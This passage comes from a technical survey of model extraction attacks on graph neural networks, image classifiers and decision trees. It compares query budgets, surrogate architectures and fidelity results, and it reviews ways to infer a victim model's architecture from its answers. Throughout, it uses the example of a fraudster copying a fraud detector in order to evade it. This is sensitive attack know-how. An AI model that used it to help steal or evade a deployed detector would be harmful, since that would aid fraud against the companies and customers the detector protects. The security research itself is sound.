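Podhajski and colleagues also gave the attack of Shen and colleagues 100 random queries and access to the victim's embeddings. It reached 77.2% on Reddit and 90.6% on Physics, slightly worse than the attack that used only labels. On WikiCS, the two copies were about equally accurate, but the one trained on embeddings had a fidelity of 81.0%, compared with 73.6% for the one trained on labels. The WikiCS embeddings apparently contained information about the victim's particular errors that 100 labels did not.

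In the transductive tests, the attacker had only ten queries, fewer than two for each of Cora's seven classes. Against a GCN victim, a GIN surrogate with a self-supervised encoder reached 57.7% accuracy on Cora, 65.6% on Citeseer and 69.9% on Pubmed. The same surrogate trained end to end reached 39.1%, 37.8% and 57.1%. The victim's own accuracy was 83.3%, 72.1% and 80.0%. Ten labels can produce a usable classifier on some graphs, but on Cora the copy is far less accurate than the original.

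A company that returns only labels can still try to make the copy less accurate by giving some wrong answers. When the GraphSAGE victim changed 10% of its labels at random, the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.0% on Physics and from 82.5% to 79.1% on Reddit. Fidelity on Physics fell more, from 92.7% to 84.1%, probably because no surrogate can predict which test answers the victim will change at random. With ten queries, the defence weakened the attack more, lowering the accuracy of a GCN surrogate on Pubmed from 67.0% to 57.2%. The defence would be hard to justify to customers, however, because honest shops would also get wrong answers for about one buyer in ten.

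### What replaces knowledge of the architecture

This attack uses no information about the victim's architecture, but it depends on an encoder that suits the task and on data similar to the victim's.

With a GAT victim and ten queries on Cora, a GCN surrogate reached 64.3%, a GIN 51.8% and a GraphSAGE model 46.0%. None of the three shares the victim's architecture, but the best and worst differ by 18 points. When the victim was a GCN, the GIN surrogate did slightly better on Pubmed than the GCN surrogate, although the difference was within the variation between runs. The attacker seems to gain more from an encoder that fits the graph than from one that matches the victim's architecture.

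A GCN encoder suits homophilous graphs, in which linked nodes tend to share a class. In the four graphs that *Dagger* uses, on average between 79% and 92% of a node's neighbours share its class. Three of these graphs also appear in the experiments of Podhajski and colleagues. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* (2025) identifies homophily as the main factor in whether extraction succeeds when the attacker doesn't have the edges.

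On a heterophilous payment graph, an untrained GCN could make nodes of different classes harder to tell apart before the attacker makes any queries. This prediction is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report that several other extraction attacks kept high fidelity on heterophilous graphs.

The data matter at least as much, and in these experiments the attacker's graph and the victim's come from the same dataset. Podhajski and colleagues also tested weaker data on Physics. Altering half of the node features lowered the copy's accuracy only from 90.0% to 88.5%, but removing every edge lowered it to 77.3%. A damaged graph from the victim's dataset is still a fairly easy case, because a graph of another company's payments might differ in ways that random damage doesn't imitate.

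### Copying from fragments of a graph

Many extraction experiments also give the attacker better answers than the stated limits imply. According to *Dagger*, the published code for several attacks runs the victim on the full graph and then returns labels for only the queried nodes, so each label also reflects neighbours the attacker is not supposed to have.

The attacker in *Dagger* may submit only 5% of the nodes and the edges among them. If those nodes are a random sample, a submitted Cora paper with four links has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of losing all four. Losing links generally makes the victim's labels less accurate. It also makes the victim's architecture matter more. On Computer, a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, some pairs of architectures gave the same label to only 51% of nodes submitted without any neighbours, but agreed much more often when given the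 full graph.

Some classes can be missing from the victim's answers. With an APPNP victim on Cora, one of the seven classes never appeared and another appeared only once.

The attack compensates for these problems in two phases. In the first, an ordinary neural network turns each node's features into a vector, without looking at any edges. The surrogate then spreads these vectors along whatever edges the attacker has:

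H⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1 − α) Â H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + α H⁽⁰⁾

H⁽⁰⁾ contains the original vectors, and α is the share of them that the surrogate restores at each step. An isolated node's only neighbour is itself, so the formula returns its original vector no matter how many times the surrogate applies it. This design comes from APPNP and is the decoupling that the attack's full name refers to.

In the first phase, the attacker also creates extra training examples without further queries. The attacker blends the vectors of two queried nodes with different labels in random proportions, say 70% and 30%, and trains the surrogate to assign the two classes the same proportions. These examples fill in the space between the classes. In the second phase, the attacker freezes the encoder and retrains only the classifier, drawing nodes from rare classes more often and adjusting the scores for how common each class was among the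 victim's answers.

The next table shows the fidelity of the copies for four victim architectures.

| Graph | Queries | GCN | GAT | APPNP | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 73.7% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| Computer | 687 | 87.4% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| Pubmed | 985 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Physics | 1,724 | 97.2% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

The surrogate has an APPNP design, and fidelity was highest for the APPNP victim on three of the four graphs. But it was never more than 1.2 points higher than for the next best victim, so matching the architectures helped very little. The one poor result on the larger graphs, for GAT on Computer, was due to the victim's lopsided answers rather than the mismatch in architecture. Its most common label was about 70 times as frequent as its rarest.

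For comparison, *Dagger* also tested the strongest attack by Wu and colleagues, with more queries and a surrogate that had the victim's architecture. Against a GCN on Cora, that attack reached a fidelity of only 64.3% with 686 queries. On Pubmed, it reached 93.9%, compared with 91.7% for *Dagger*'s own attack, but used nearly four times as many queries.

The extra techniques help more on some graphs than on others. Leaving out the blended examples lowered fidelity to the GAT victim from 76.3% to 57.4% on Cora but made almost no difference on Pubmed. The large, dense graphs already provide enough labels at a 5% budget. On Pubmed and Physics, even 1% of the nodes gave competitive results.

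Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. First, the weight given to the blended examples was tuned separately for each combination of graph and victim architecture, which a real attacker could not do without knowing the architecture. The advantage from this tuning is probably small, since results on Pubmed and Physics barely changed with the weight. Second, the queried nodes come from the victim's own training set, where a model usually makes fewer mistakes. A fraudster would query accounts that the company's model had never seen.

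### What the copy takes from the victim

If the victim is right 96% of the time, an attacker who queries 100 nodes gets about 96 true labels. An attacker who already had the true labels could therefore train nearly the same head without the victim. A direct control would be to train one head on the victim's answers and another on the true labels of the same 100 nodes, then compare their fidelity. Neither Podhajski and colleagues nor *Dagger* reports such a test.

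In the experiment with changed labels, replacing about ten of the 100 answers on Physics with wrong ones lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 1.2 points. Correcting the victim's four errors would probably change it even less. This comparison is rough because a model's errors follow patterns, so the surrogate may learn more from them than from random errors. On WikiCS, where the victim is wrong about 27% of the time, training on true labels instead of the victim's answers could produce a quite different surrogate.

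A surrogate can have high fidelity without having learned the victim's peculiarities, because any two accurate models agree on most inputs. If one model is right on 96.0% of nodes and the other on 91.2%, they must agree on at least 87.2%. Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between their surrogates' accuracy and fidelity. They suggest that an attacker who needs fidelity may as well aim for accuracy, which is easier to check.

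We can separate the two a little by looking at the victim's errors. Accuracy and fidelity both count the nodes that both models classify correctly, so these cancel when we subtract one from the other:

fidelity − accuracy = R − C

R is the share of all test nodes on which the surrogate repeats the victim's error, and C is the share on which it gets right what the victim got wrong. For the 100-query copy on Physics, R − C is 92.7 − 91.2 = 1.5 points. The victim is wrong on 4.0% of nodes, so R must lie between 1.5 and 2.75 points, which means the copy repeats between 38% and 69% of the victim's errors. On Reddit, the same calculation gives 4% to 52%, a range too wide to be of much use.

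A model can repeat the victim's errors without copying it, because some nodes are hard for any model. One of the attacks by Wu and colleagues serves as a control, since the attacker never queries the victim and trains a GCN on a shadow graph that has its own labels. On Pubmed, this GCN was 79.9% accurate and agreed with the victim on 81.8% of nodes, so it too repeated the victim's errors more often than it corrected them.

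The same control shows that a moderate number of queries can add little. In another attack, Wu and colleagues kept the shadow graph and added the victim model's outputs for about 10% of the nodes.

| Graph | Fidelity without queries | Fidelity with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Citeseer | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pubmed | 81.8% | 83.7% |

An attacker with a good labelled graph thus gained at most about two points from querying the victim. Shen and colleagues conclude that queries help more, because their surrogates reached 90% to 92% on Pubmed, well above the 81.8% of the attack without queries. But their victims were also about ten points more accurate than the victim of Wu and colleagues, and that alone would raise fidelity.

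Podhajski and colleagues use McNemar's test as further evidence that the copy is similar to the victim. The test compares the number of nodes that only the victim gets right with the number that only the copy gets right. They ran it on 70 test nodes and treated a higher p-value as a sign of greater similarity. However, two models can make the same number of errors on entirely different nodes, so the test can't show that the copy reproduces the victim's errors. Seventy nodes are also too few to detect modest differences.

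The answers are still useful to an attacker when true labels are hard to get. Anyone can read the papers in a citation graph and label them by topic, but a fraudster has no comparable way to find out which of a shop's other customers are fraudulent. The company's detector provides a fairly good guess for a small fee, so for someone who wants a working fraud detector, the theft consists mainly of getting the company to label data.

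Evasion requires more, because the fraudster has to know where the victim switches from "fraud" to "legitimate". *Dagger* measures agreement separately on boundary nodes, where the victim's two most likely classes differ by less than 0.2 in probability. For the GCN victim on Physics, the copy agreed with the victim on 97.2% of nodes overall but only 59.3% of boundary nodes. On Cora, the figures were 73.7% and 32.9%. A copy can therefore agree with the victim on almost all nodes and still predict poorly which fake payments would change an account's label.

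## What happens when the copy has a different architecture

In many extraction experiments the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's, but the attack, the data and the number of queries also change from one experiment to the next. To isolate the effect of a mismatch, an experimenter has to vary only the two architectures, which Zhao and colleagues did as part of their benchmark. The loss of fidelity ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, though on some graphs the mismatched surrogate was the better copy.

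### Extra queries soon stop helping

The benchmark runs twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs. Eleven are versions of attacks from Wu and colleagues, DeFazio and Ramesh, Zhuang and colleagues, and *CEGA*. The twelfth begins by reconstructing missing edges. The benchmark tests each attack at five query budgets, equal to 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the graph's nodes. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs.

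The simplest attack, MEA0, just trains a surrogate on the victim's outputs. On Pubmed, its fidelity rose from 80.0% to 90.6% as the query budget grew from 5% to 25% of the nodes, but reached only 94.2% when the attacker queried every node. On Cora, fidelity was 68.5% with 54 queries, 87.5% with both 677 and 2,031, and 88.7% with all 2,708 nodes queried. Since that is the entire graph, a shortage of queries can hardly explain the remaining disagreement.

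Extra queries helped least on RomanEmpire, a heterophilous graph of the words in a Wikipedia article. Fidelity rose from 61.6% with 453 queries to only 64.7% with 22,662. Zhao and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the graph's structure, but all the surrogates in this test were GCNs, and a surrogate with a different architecture did much better.

### Nine pairings on four graphs

For the architecture test, Zhao and colleagues trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE victim on each of four graphs, then copied each victim with each of the three architectures. They used MEA0 with a budget of 25% of the nodes and repeated each pairing with three random seeds. The table gives the average fidelity. The figures for the GCN surrogate on Cora come from a second run of the test.

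| Graph | Victim | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 87.5% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Cora | GAT | 82.8% | 90.6% | 87.0% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 84.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Computers | GCN | 75.8% | 60.5% | 45.9% |
| Computers | GAT | 76.1% | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| Computers | GraphSAGE | 60.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | GCN | 83.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
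| OGBN-Arxiv | GAT | 44.9% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |
| RomanEmpire | GCN | 63.1% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| RomanEmpire | GAT | 53.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| RomanEmpire | GraphSAGE | 38.5% | 47.9% | 92.3% |

On Cora, the worst mismatch between surrogate and victim architectures in the original run still gave a fidelity of 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as only 4 points below the matched case, which is true if the matched case is a GCN copying a GCN. The loss is larger when the victim is a GraphSAGE model. A GraphSAGE surrogate disagreed with it on 4% of nodes, and a GCN surrogate disagreed on 16%.

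The results on Computers are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. When a GraphSAGE surrogate copied the GCN victim, fidelity averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 27.8 points. The matched surrogate did 30 points better, but with three seeds the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. The victim was also unstable, since the benchmark's default GCN averaged 44.6% accuracy on this graph with a standard deviation of 22.4 points.

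Averages over three seeds can be misleading on the Computers dataset, as another result from the benchmark shows. One of the data-free attacks had an average fidelity of 28.4% at four of the five budgets because all three surrogates collapsed to predicting a single class. When Zhao and colleagues reran the attack with ten seeds, three to six of the ten surrogates collapsed at those budgets, and the average fidelity was between 44% and 51%.

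The other two large effects vary much less, with standard deviations of five points or less. On OGBN-Arxiv, a GCN surrogate copied the GCN victim well but agreed with the GAT and GraphSAGE victims on fewer than half of the nodes. On RomanEmpire, a GraphSAGE surrogate beat the matched surrogate by almost 20 points when the victim was a GCN, and by a small margin when it was a GAT. The GraphSAGE surrogate reached 82.7% on the GCN victim with about 5,700 queries, while a GCN surrogate reached 64.7% with four times as many, so the ceiling on this graph came largely from the surrogate.

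Some difference in set-up other than architecture also affected these figures. In the benchmark's main results, MEA0 reached 77.0% on RomanEmpire with the same budget, about 14 points higher than the 63.1% for the matched GCN pair here.

The fraud-screening company returns only hard labels, so it matters whether the pattern holds without scores. Zhao and colleagues tested this for the GCN surrogate. On OGBN-Arxiv, its fidelity was 78.7% for the GCN victim, 50.4% for GAT and 47.6% for GraphSAGE, so the mismatch still lowered fidelity by about 30 points. On RomanEmpire, hiding the scores raised fidelity for all three victims, probably because an inaccurate victim's scores are poor training targets for the surrogate.

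### Which surrogate should an attacker choose?

Suppose an attacker wants to copy a model trained on OGBN-Arxiv and knows only that it is a GCN, a GAT or a GraphSAGE model. If the three are equally likely, the expected fidelity of a GCN surrogate is

(83.1 + 44.9 + 41.9)/3 = 56.6%

The next table repeats this calculation for each surrogate and graph, with the worst of the three cases in brackets.

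| Graph | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.8% (82.8%) | 88.7% (86.0%) | 90.5% (87.0%) |
| Computers | 70.9% (60.7%) | 77.2% (60.5%) | 65.3% (45.9%) |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 56.6% (41.9%) | 71.5% (62.4%) | 81.4% (63.0%) |
| RomanEmpire | 51.8% (38.5%) | 66.3% (47.9%) | 84.4% (78.3%) |

The GCN surrogate doesn't have the highest average fidelity on any of the four graphs. On OGBN-Arxiv, a GraphSAGE surrogate's fidelity is about 25 points higher than the GCN surrogate's on average and 21 points higher in the worst case. GraphSAGE also has higher fidelity there than a GAT surrogate for all three victims, though the difference is negligible for the GCN victim.

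An attacker may have reason to think that a GCN is more likely than the alternatives. Let p be the probability that the victim is a GCN, and suppose that the other two share the rest equally. The expected fidelities on OGBN-Arxiv are then

GCN surrogate: 83.1p + 43.4(1 − p)

GraphSAGE surrogate: 63.0p + 90.6(1 − p)

The GCN surrogate is the better choice only when p, the probability that the victim is a GCN, is above about 0.70, because it gains 20 points of fidelity if the victim is a GCN and loses 47 if it isn't. The split of the remaining probability between GAT and GraphSAGE hardly affects this threshold. Measurement uncertainty matters more, because a five-point change in the fidelity of the matched GCN pair could move the threshold as low as 0.65 or as high as 0.76.

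On RomanEmpire, a GraphSAGE surrogate is the best choice even if the attacker is certain that the victim is a GCN.

Assuming a GCN can therefore make an attack look either stronger or weaker than it is. On OGBN-Arxiv, testing a GCN surrogate only on a GCN victim gives a fidelity of 83.1%, which overstates the attack because the same method would reach only 44.9% on a GAT. Testing it on all three victims gives an average of 56.6%, which understates the risk to them because an attacker who picked a GraphSAGE surrogate would average 81.4%.

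The attacker need not commit to one surrogate. It could set aside some of the victim's answers, train all three architectures on the rest, and keep the surrogate that best predicts the answers it set aside. A complete MEA0 run took only 0.7 to 2.2 minutes on the seven smaller homophilous graphs, even when the attacker queried every node. On OGBN-Arxiv, where the budget is about 42,000 queries, setting aside 1,000 answers would measure each surrogate's fidelity with a standard error of 1.6 points. Picking the best surrogate for each victim would give an average fidelity of 88.1%.

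Zhao and colleagues don't test this strategy, and it works less well with few queries. If a fraudster has 100 answers and sets aside 30, the standard error can be as large as 9 percentage points. With an error that large, the fraudster can rule out a terrible surrogate but can't rank two decent ones. The strategy also doesn't identify the victim's architecture. For the GAT victim on OGBN-Arxiv, it would choose GraphSAGE.

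### Why a mismatched surrogate can be better

The nine pairings don't show why some surrogates copy better than others. One plausible reason is that GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. In the earlier example of a disputed and a clean account with three neighbours each, the GCN's plain mean was 1/4 for both, so a one-layer GCN surrogate must give them the same label whatever its weights. If a GraphSAGE victim labels them differently, the surrogate can't match both labels.

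A GraphSAGE surrogate can imitate the GCN in this example by giving a weight of 1/4 to the account's own feature and 3/4 to the mean of its neighbours' features, which produces 1/4 for both accounts. The match is exact only when every node has the same number of neighbours, because the right weights depend on that number. Still, the example suggests that GraphSAGE should copy a GCN better than a GCN copies GraphSAGE.

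This happened on RomanEmpire, where the fidelities were 82.7% and 38.5%. The same asymmetry appears on OGBN-Arxiv (63.0% and 41.9%), but there a GCN surrogate copied the GCN victim 20 points better than a GraphSAGE surrogate did. The separate term for a node's own features can't explain that advantage.

Capacity is another candidate. The benchmark's default GCN has only 16 hidden units, which is very few for separating the 40 classes of OGBN-Arxiv. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracy of some wider models, trained on the true labels:

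| Model | OGBN-Arxiv | RomanEmpire |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, 16 hidden units | 37.7% | 42.8% |
| GCN, 128 hidden units | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| GraphSAGE, 128 hidden units | 54.9% | 77.5% |

Widening the GCN closed most of the gap to GraphSAGE on OGBN-Arxiv, but less than a tenth of it on RomanEmpire. The main problem may be capacity on OGBN-Arxiv and the mixing of features on RomanEmpire. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns accuracy and the wider GCN also ran on different software. A direct test would repeat the nine pairings with surrogates of several widths.

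*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* also suggests that a larger surrogate improves fidelity more than accuracy. Surrogates based on GPS, an architecture that adds attention across the whole graph to the usual message passing between neighbouring nodes, reproduced the victim's decisions best. Small GCN and GAT surrogates often matched the victim's accuracy with far fewer parameters. GPS would therefore mainly suit an attacker preparing an evasion attack. These surrogates differ in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

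The victim's low accuracy makes the results on OGBN-Arxiv harder to interpret. If the GCN victim was right on about 37.7% of nodes, like the default model, a surrogate that agreed with it on 83.1% must have repeated its error on at least 45.4% of all nodes, or nearly three-quarters of the victim's errors. Two narrow GCNs may fail in similar ways, which would give the matched surrogate an advantage that disappears when the victim is a better model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, 2025) found that more accurate victims can be copied with higher fidelity, so differences between victims in the benchmark may partly reflect how well each one learned its task.

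### The role of homophily

Zhao and colleagues also ran the GCN surrogate against all three victims on each of the ten graphs. The table shows six of these graphs, in order of homophily.

| Graph | Homophily | Classes | GCN victim | GAT victim | GraphSAGE victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.93 | 5 | 97.1% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 3 | 94.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 6 | 79.7% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
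| OGBN-Arxiv | 0.70 | 40 | 83.6% | 45.3% | 41.7% |
| AmazonRatings | 0.45 | 5 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
| RomanEmpire | 0.29 | 18 | 63.1% | 54.8% | 38.6% |

The GCN surrogate did 23 to 42 points worse with GraphSAGE than with the GCN on the three least homophilous graphs. On the other seven, the gap was at most 10 points. When linked nodes share a class, a node's own features and its neighbours' features usually indicate the same class, so how a model combines them matters less.

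But homophily can't be the whole explanation. Citeseer and OGBN-Arxiv have similar homophily, yet the gap was 42 points on OGBN-Arxiv and there was none on Citeseer. The number of classes is a likely reason, but the benchmark doesn't vary it separately.

Results on AmazonRatings, a network of products whose classes are customer ratings, help distinguish between the explanations. The GCN surrogate copied a GAT almost as well as it copied another GCN, but did more than 20 points worse on GraphSAGE. A GAT changes the mixing proportions but, unlike GraphSAGE, has no separate term for a node's own features, so the result fits the explanation based on that term. Capacity is less likely to be the problem because there are only five classes.

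The two heterophilous graphs are more relevant to the fraudster. If the company's payment graph resembles them and its engineers chose a model that keeps an account's features separate from those of its neighbors, a GCN would be a poor surrogate and GraphSAGE would be a better starting point.

### Mismatch in image classifiers

Experiments on images support the idea that it is hard to copy a complex model with a simple one. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) presents an extraction attack that needs only hard labels and takes its queries from public data. In each round, the attack selects the images on which the current surrogate's predictions are most uncertain and narrows them to a varied subset. It then queries the images in that subset closest to earlier ones on which the surrogate's and victim's predictions differed most.

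The attacks targeted two classifiers of handwritten digits, which were queried with handwritten letters, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Logistic regression, the simplest model here, can separate classes only with straight boundaries. The column headings in the paper's results table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its text.

| Victim | Surrogate | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
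|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 5,130 | 82.4% |
| Logistic regression | Convolutional network | 5,130 | 85.4% |
| Convolutional network | Logistic regression | 5,440 | 57.8% |
| Convolutional network | Convolutional network | 5,440 | 91.6% |
| ResNet | Simpler convolutional network | 8,429 | 56.1% |
| ResNet | ResNet18 | 8,429 | 71.7% |

A surrogate more complex than the victim lost no accuracy, while a simpler one lost 34 points on the digits and 16 on the photographs. Karmakar and Basu suggest that the simpler model can't represent the complex model's curved boundaries. This explanation needs refining, because logistic regression reached 90.8% when trained on the digits themselves. It probably fit the convolutional network's answers to letters poorly, because those answers needn't follow any pattern that straight boundaries can capture. These results measure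 accuracy, so they don't show how many of the victim's errors the surrogate copied.

A second image experiment contradicts the rule that a complex surrogate can copy anything. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends the victim unrelated photographs and uses the victim's answers to retrain a publicly available network. Their attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs and received full probabilities. Some victims were themselves retrained versions of a public ResNet34, and others were small networks trained from scratch.

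| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet34 surrogate | VGG16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Atli and colleagues list a difference in architecture among the conditions that weaken the attack. But replacing the ResNet34 surrogate, which matched the victim's architecture, with VGG16 lowered performance by only about 5 points as long as both models were pre-trained. Performance fell much more with victims trained from scratch, even though these were much simpler than the surrogates.

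Shared pre-training is a more plausible explanation. Two networks that were both trained on ImageNet are likely to respond to ImageNet photographs in related ways, so the attacker can learn a good deal about the victim from its answers. A small network trained only on traffic signs may give nearly arbitrary answers to photographs of dogs. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the victims trained from scratch also differed in architecture and training algorithm. Training a ResNet34 victim from scratch with the original algorithm would isolate the effect of pre-training.

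The two image experiments also used different queries and different kinds of answers, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good (2025)*, a study of how researchers evaluate extraction attacks on image classifiers, found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks can be compared with one another.

### When the victim is a set of decision trees

A fraud detector may use decision trees instead of a neural network. *From Counterfactuals to Trees (2025)* examines attacks on decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Two of the attacks train a surrogate on the victim's answers and on counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. Both attacks worked better when the surrogate was the same type of model as the victim, but knowing the victim's hyperparameters didn't help further.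 A fraudster facing such a detector would therefore gain more from learning that it uses trees than from learning how deep they are.

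## Inferring the architecture from the victim's answers

On some graphs, a poorly chosen surrogate lowers an extraction attack's fidelity by tens of points. An attacker might therefore try to work out the victim's architecture from its answers before choosing a surrogate. Researchers have done this for image classifiers and language models, but usually with more detailed answers than the fraud-screening company gives.

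### A classifier of classifiers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) trained thousands of models with known attributes and sent them all the same inputs. They then trained a classifier, the metamodel, to predict a model's attributes from its answers. To infer a victim's attributes, the attacker sends it the same inputs and passes its answers to the metamodel.

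The models were convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They differed in twelve attributes. Eight described the architecture, such as the activation function and the number of layers, and four described the training, such as the optimisation algorithm and the amount of data. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, dropped those with less than 98% accuracy, and added ensembles of otherwise identical networks, for a total of 11,282 models. Training took 40 GPU-days. By default, the metamodel learned from 5,000 of these models, and another 1,000 served as victims.

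The simplest version uses a fixed set of ordinary digit images x₁, …, xₙ. Let f be one of the training models, yₐ the true value of its attribute a, and mₐ the metamodel's prediction of that value. With ℓ as the penalty for a wrong prediction, training chooses the metamodel's weights θ to solve

min_θ E_f [ Σₐ ℓ( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); θ), yₐ ) ]

where E_f is the average over the training models. With 100 images and ten probabilities per image, the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers about each model.

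Another version needs no separate metamodel. It crafts a single image x so that the victim's own answer gives away one attribute:

min_x E_f [ ℓ( f(x), yₐ ) ]

One such image makes networks output "1" if they use max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and "0" if they don't. The attacker needs gradients from the training models, but only a label from the victim. Each image tests one attribute, so testing all twelve takes twelve queries. The combined version uses the first objective but optimises the images and the metamodel's weights together.

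The table gives the average accuracy over the twelve attributes.

| Method | Answer from the victim | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | – | 34.9% |
| Fixed images | Probabilities | 100 | 73.4% |
| Fixed images | Ranking of the ten digits | 100 | 69.7% |
| Fixed images | Least likely digit | 100 | 54.4% |
| Fixed images | Most likely digit | 100 | 39.5% |
| Crafted image | Most likely digit | 1 per attribute | 52.7% |
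| Combined | Scores | 100 | 80.1% |

With ordinary images and hard labels, 100 queries improved on chance by less than five percentage points. All the networks were at least 98% accurate, so they gave nearly the same labels. Oh and colleagues' conclusion that 100 single-label answers reveal a great deal holds only when the label is the least likely digit, which a service would rarely return. For a fraud detector with two classes, the least likely class is always the one it didn't predict, so returning it adds no information.

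An attacker can infer much more from a label by using crafted images, but only about some attributes. From a single label, the attack predicted whether the victim used max pooling with 94.8% accuracy and the size of its convolution filters with 88.5%, where chance is 50% for both. Accuracy was 41.0% for the number of fully connected layers, compared with 33.3% by chance, and slightly below chance for ensembles. Oh and colleagues suspect that the method suits attributes tied to the spatial structure of an image.

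Crafted images also look unnatural, which makes the attack easier to detect. A shop that tried this on the fraud detector would have to submit accounts with implausible patterns of payments. Since the detector gives only two answers, one query could at best divide the possible architectures into two groups.

### Victims unlike the training models

Oh and colleagues also tested victims that differed from everything in the metamodel's training set, and measured how much of the metamodel's advantage over chance remained. When the metamodel had seen only networks with two or three convolutional layers and the victims had four, the combined method kept 92% of its advantage. It kept 81% when the victims also had more fully connected layers than any training model, and 70% when both their optimisation algorithm and their batch size were new.

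These figures exclude attributes that were new to the metamodel. A metamodel trained without four-layer networks cannot predict "four layers", and one trained only on GNNs would assign some GNN architecture to a victim made of decision trees.

The metamodel's accuracy falls further when the victim was trained on unfamiliar data. In *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a metamodel trained on networks that classified cartoons predicted the attributes of victims trained on cartoons with about 80% accuracy. Its accuracy was only about 40%, close to chance, for victims trained on photographs or sketches. A fraudster who trained candidate models on public citation graphs would probably face a similar problem, because the company trained its detector on payments.

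DREAM tries to remove this dependence by requiring the attacker to know only the victim's classes. The attacker trains candidate models on several styles of data with those classes. A generator network turns each model's answers into features, and one discriminator per style learns to distinguish that style's features from the rest. The generator learns to produce features that the discriminators can't tell apart, so the features should depend more on the model than on its training data. Li, Yu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, but their attacker sees the victim's output probabilities and has to train even more candidates.

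### What knowing the family adds

For a more realistic test, Oh and colleagues used 19 publicly available ImageNet classifiers from five families. They held out one network from each family and used fixed images to predict its family. Accuracy was 90.4% with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance. The metamodel had few training examples because each family had only two to five members.

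They then designed adversarial images on surrogates from one family or on one surrogate from each of the five families. The next table shows the victims' misclassification rates.

| Victim's family | No attack | Surrogates from the same family | One surrogate from each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 64% | 70% |
| VGG | 32% | 96% | 93% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 95% | 93% |
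| ResNet | 30% | 87% | 75% |
| DenseNet | 29% | 90% | 80% |

Knowing the victim's architecture family helped most against ResNet and DenseNet. It weakened the attack against SqueezeNet, probably because only one other SqueezeNet was available as a surrogate. Overall, predicting the family first gave a misclassification rate of 85.7%, close to the 86.2% for an attacker who was told the family. Using surrogates from all five families gave 82.2% and needed no queries for identification.

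The gain was therefore only 3.5 points over a sensible alternative. An attacker who picked one family at random would do much worse, averaging about 66% across all 25 combinations of surrogate and victim family. Identifying the victim's family is much more valuable to an attacker who can use only one kind of surrogate than to one who can attack several at once.

### When identifying first pays

Suppose the attacker has a budget of B queries and spends k of them on identification, which gives the right architecture with probability a. Let s₁ be the attack's success rate with the right architecture, s₂ its success rate after a wrong identification, and s₀ the success rate of the best attack that skips identification. Identifying first pays if

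a·s₁(B − k) + (1 − a)·s₂(B − k) > s₀(B)

An attacker with a tight query budget can't spare k queries to infer the architecture. The extraction attack of Podhajski and colleagues can succeed with only 100 labels. With that budget, a metamodel that used 100 queries would leave none for training the copy, and it would probably learn little about the architecture from hard labels on ordinary inputs.

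Zhao and colleagues allowed 42,000 queries on OGBN-Arxiv. Using 100 of them to identify the architecture would hardly weaken the extraction, and choosing the right surrogate made a difference of up to 49 points. Even then, the attacker could train several surrogates and compare them on held-out answers instead of using a metamodel. Oh and colleagues found that the choice of ordinary images made little difference to their metamodel, so an attacker could use the same answers to identify the victim's architecture and to train the copy.

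Some attributes of the victim's architecture aren't worth inferring. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) presents an attack whose derivation requires the number of layers in the victim. The experiments assumed four layers, although the victims were a two-layer GCN and seven-layer JKNets. The results were not sensitive to this number, so an attacker would have gained little by learning the true depth.

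The compute needed to train the metamodel also matters, although the attacker trains it only once for a whole class of victims. Digit classifiers take about five minutes each to train. Oh and colleagues considered training thousands of ImageNet classifiers too computationally demanding, so they used 19 existing ones.

### Telling a graph network from other models

A fraudster may first need to know whether the detector is a neural network at all. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Sniffer*, built a system that tests for four types of model in a fixed order:

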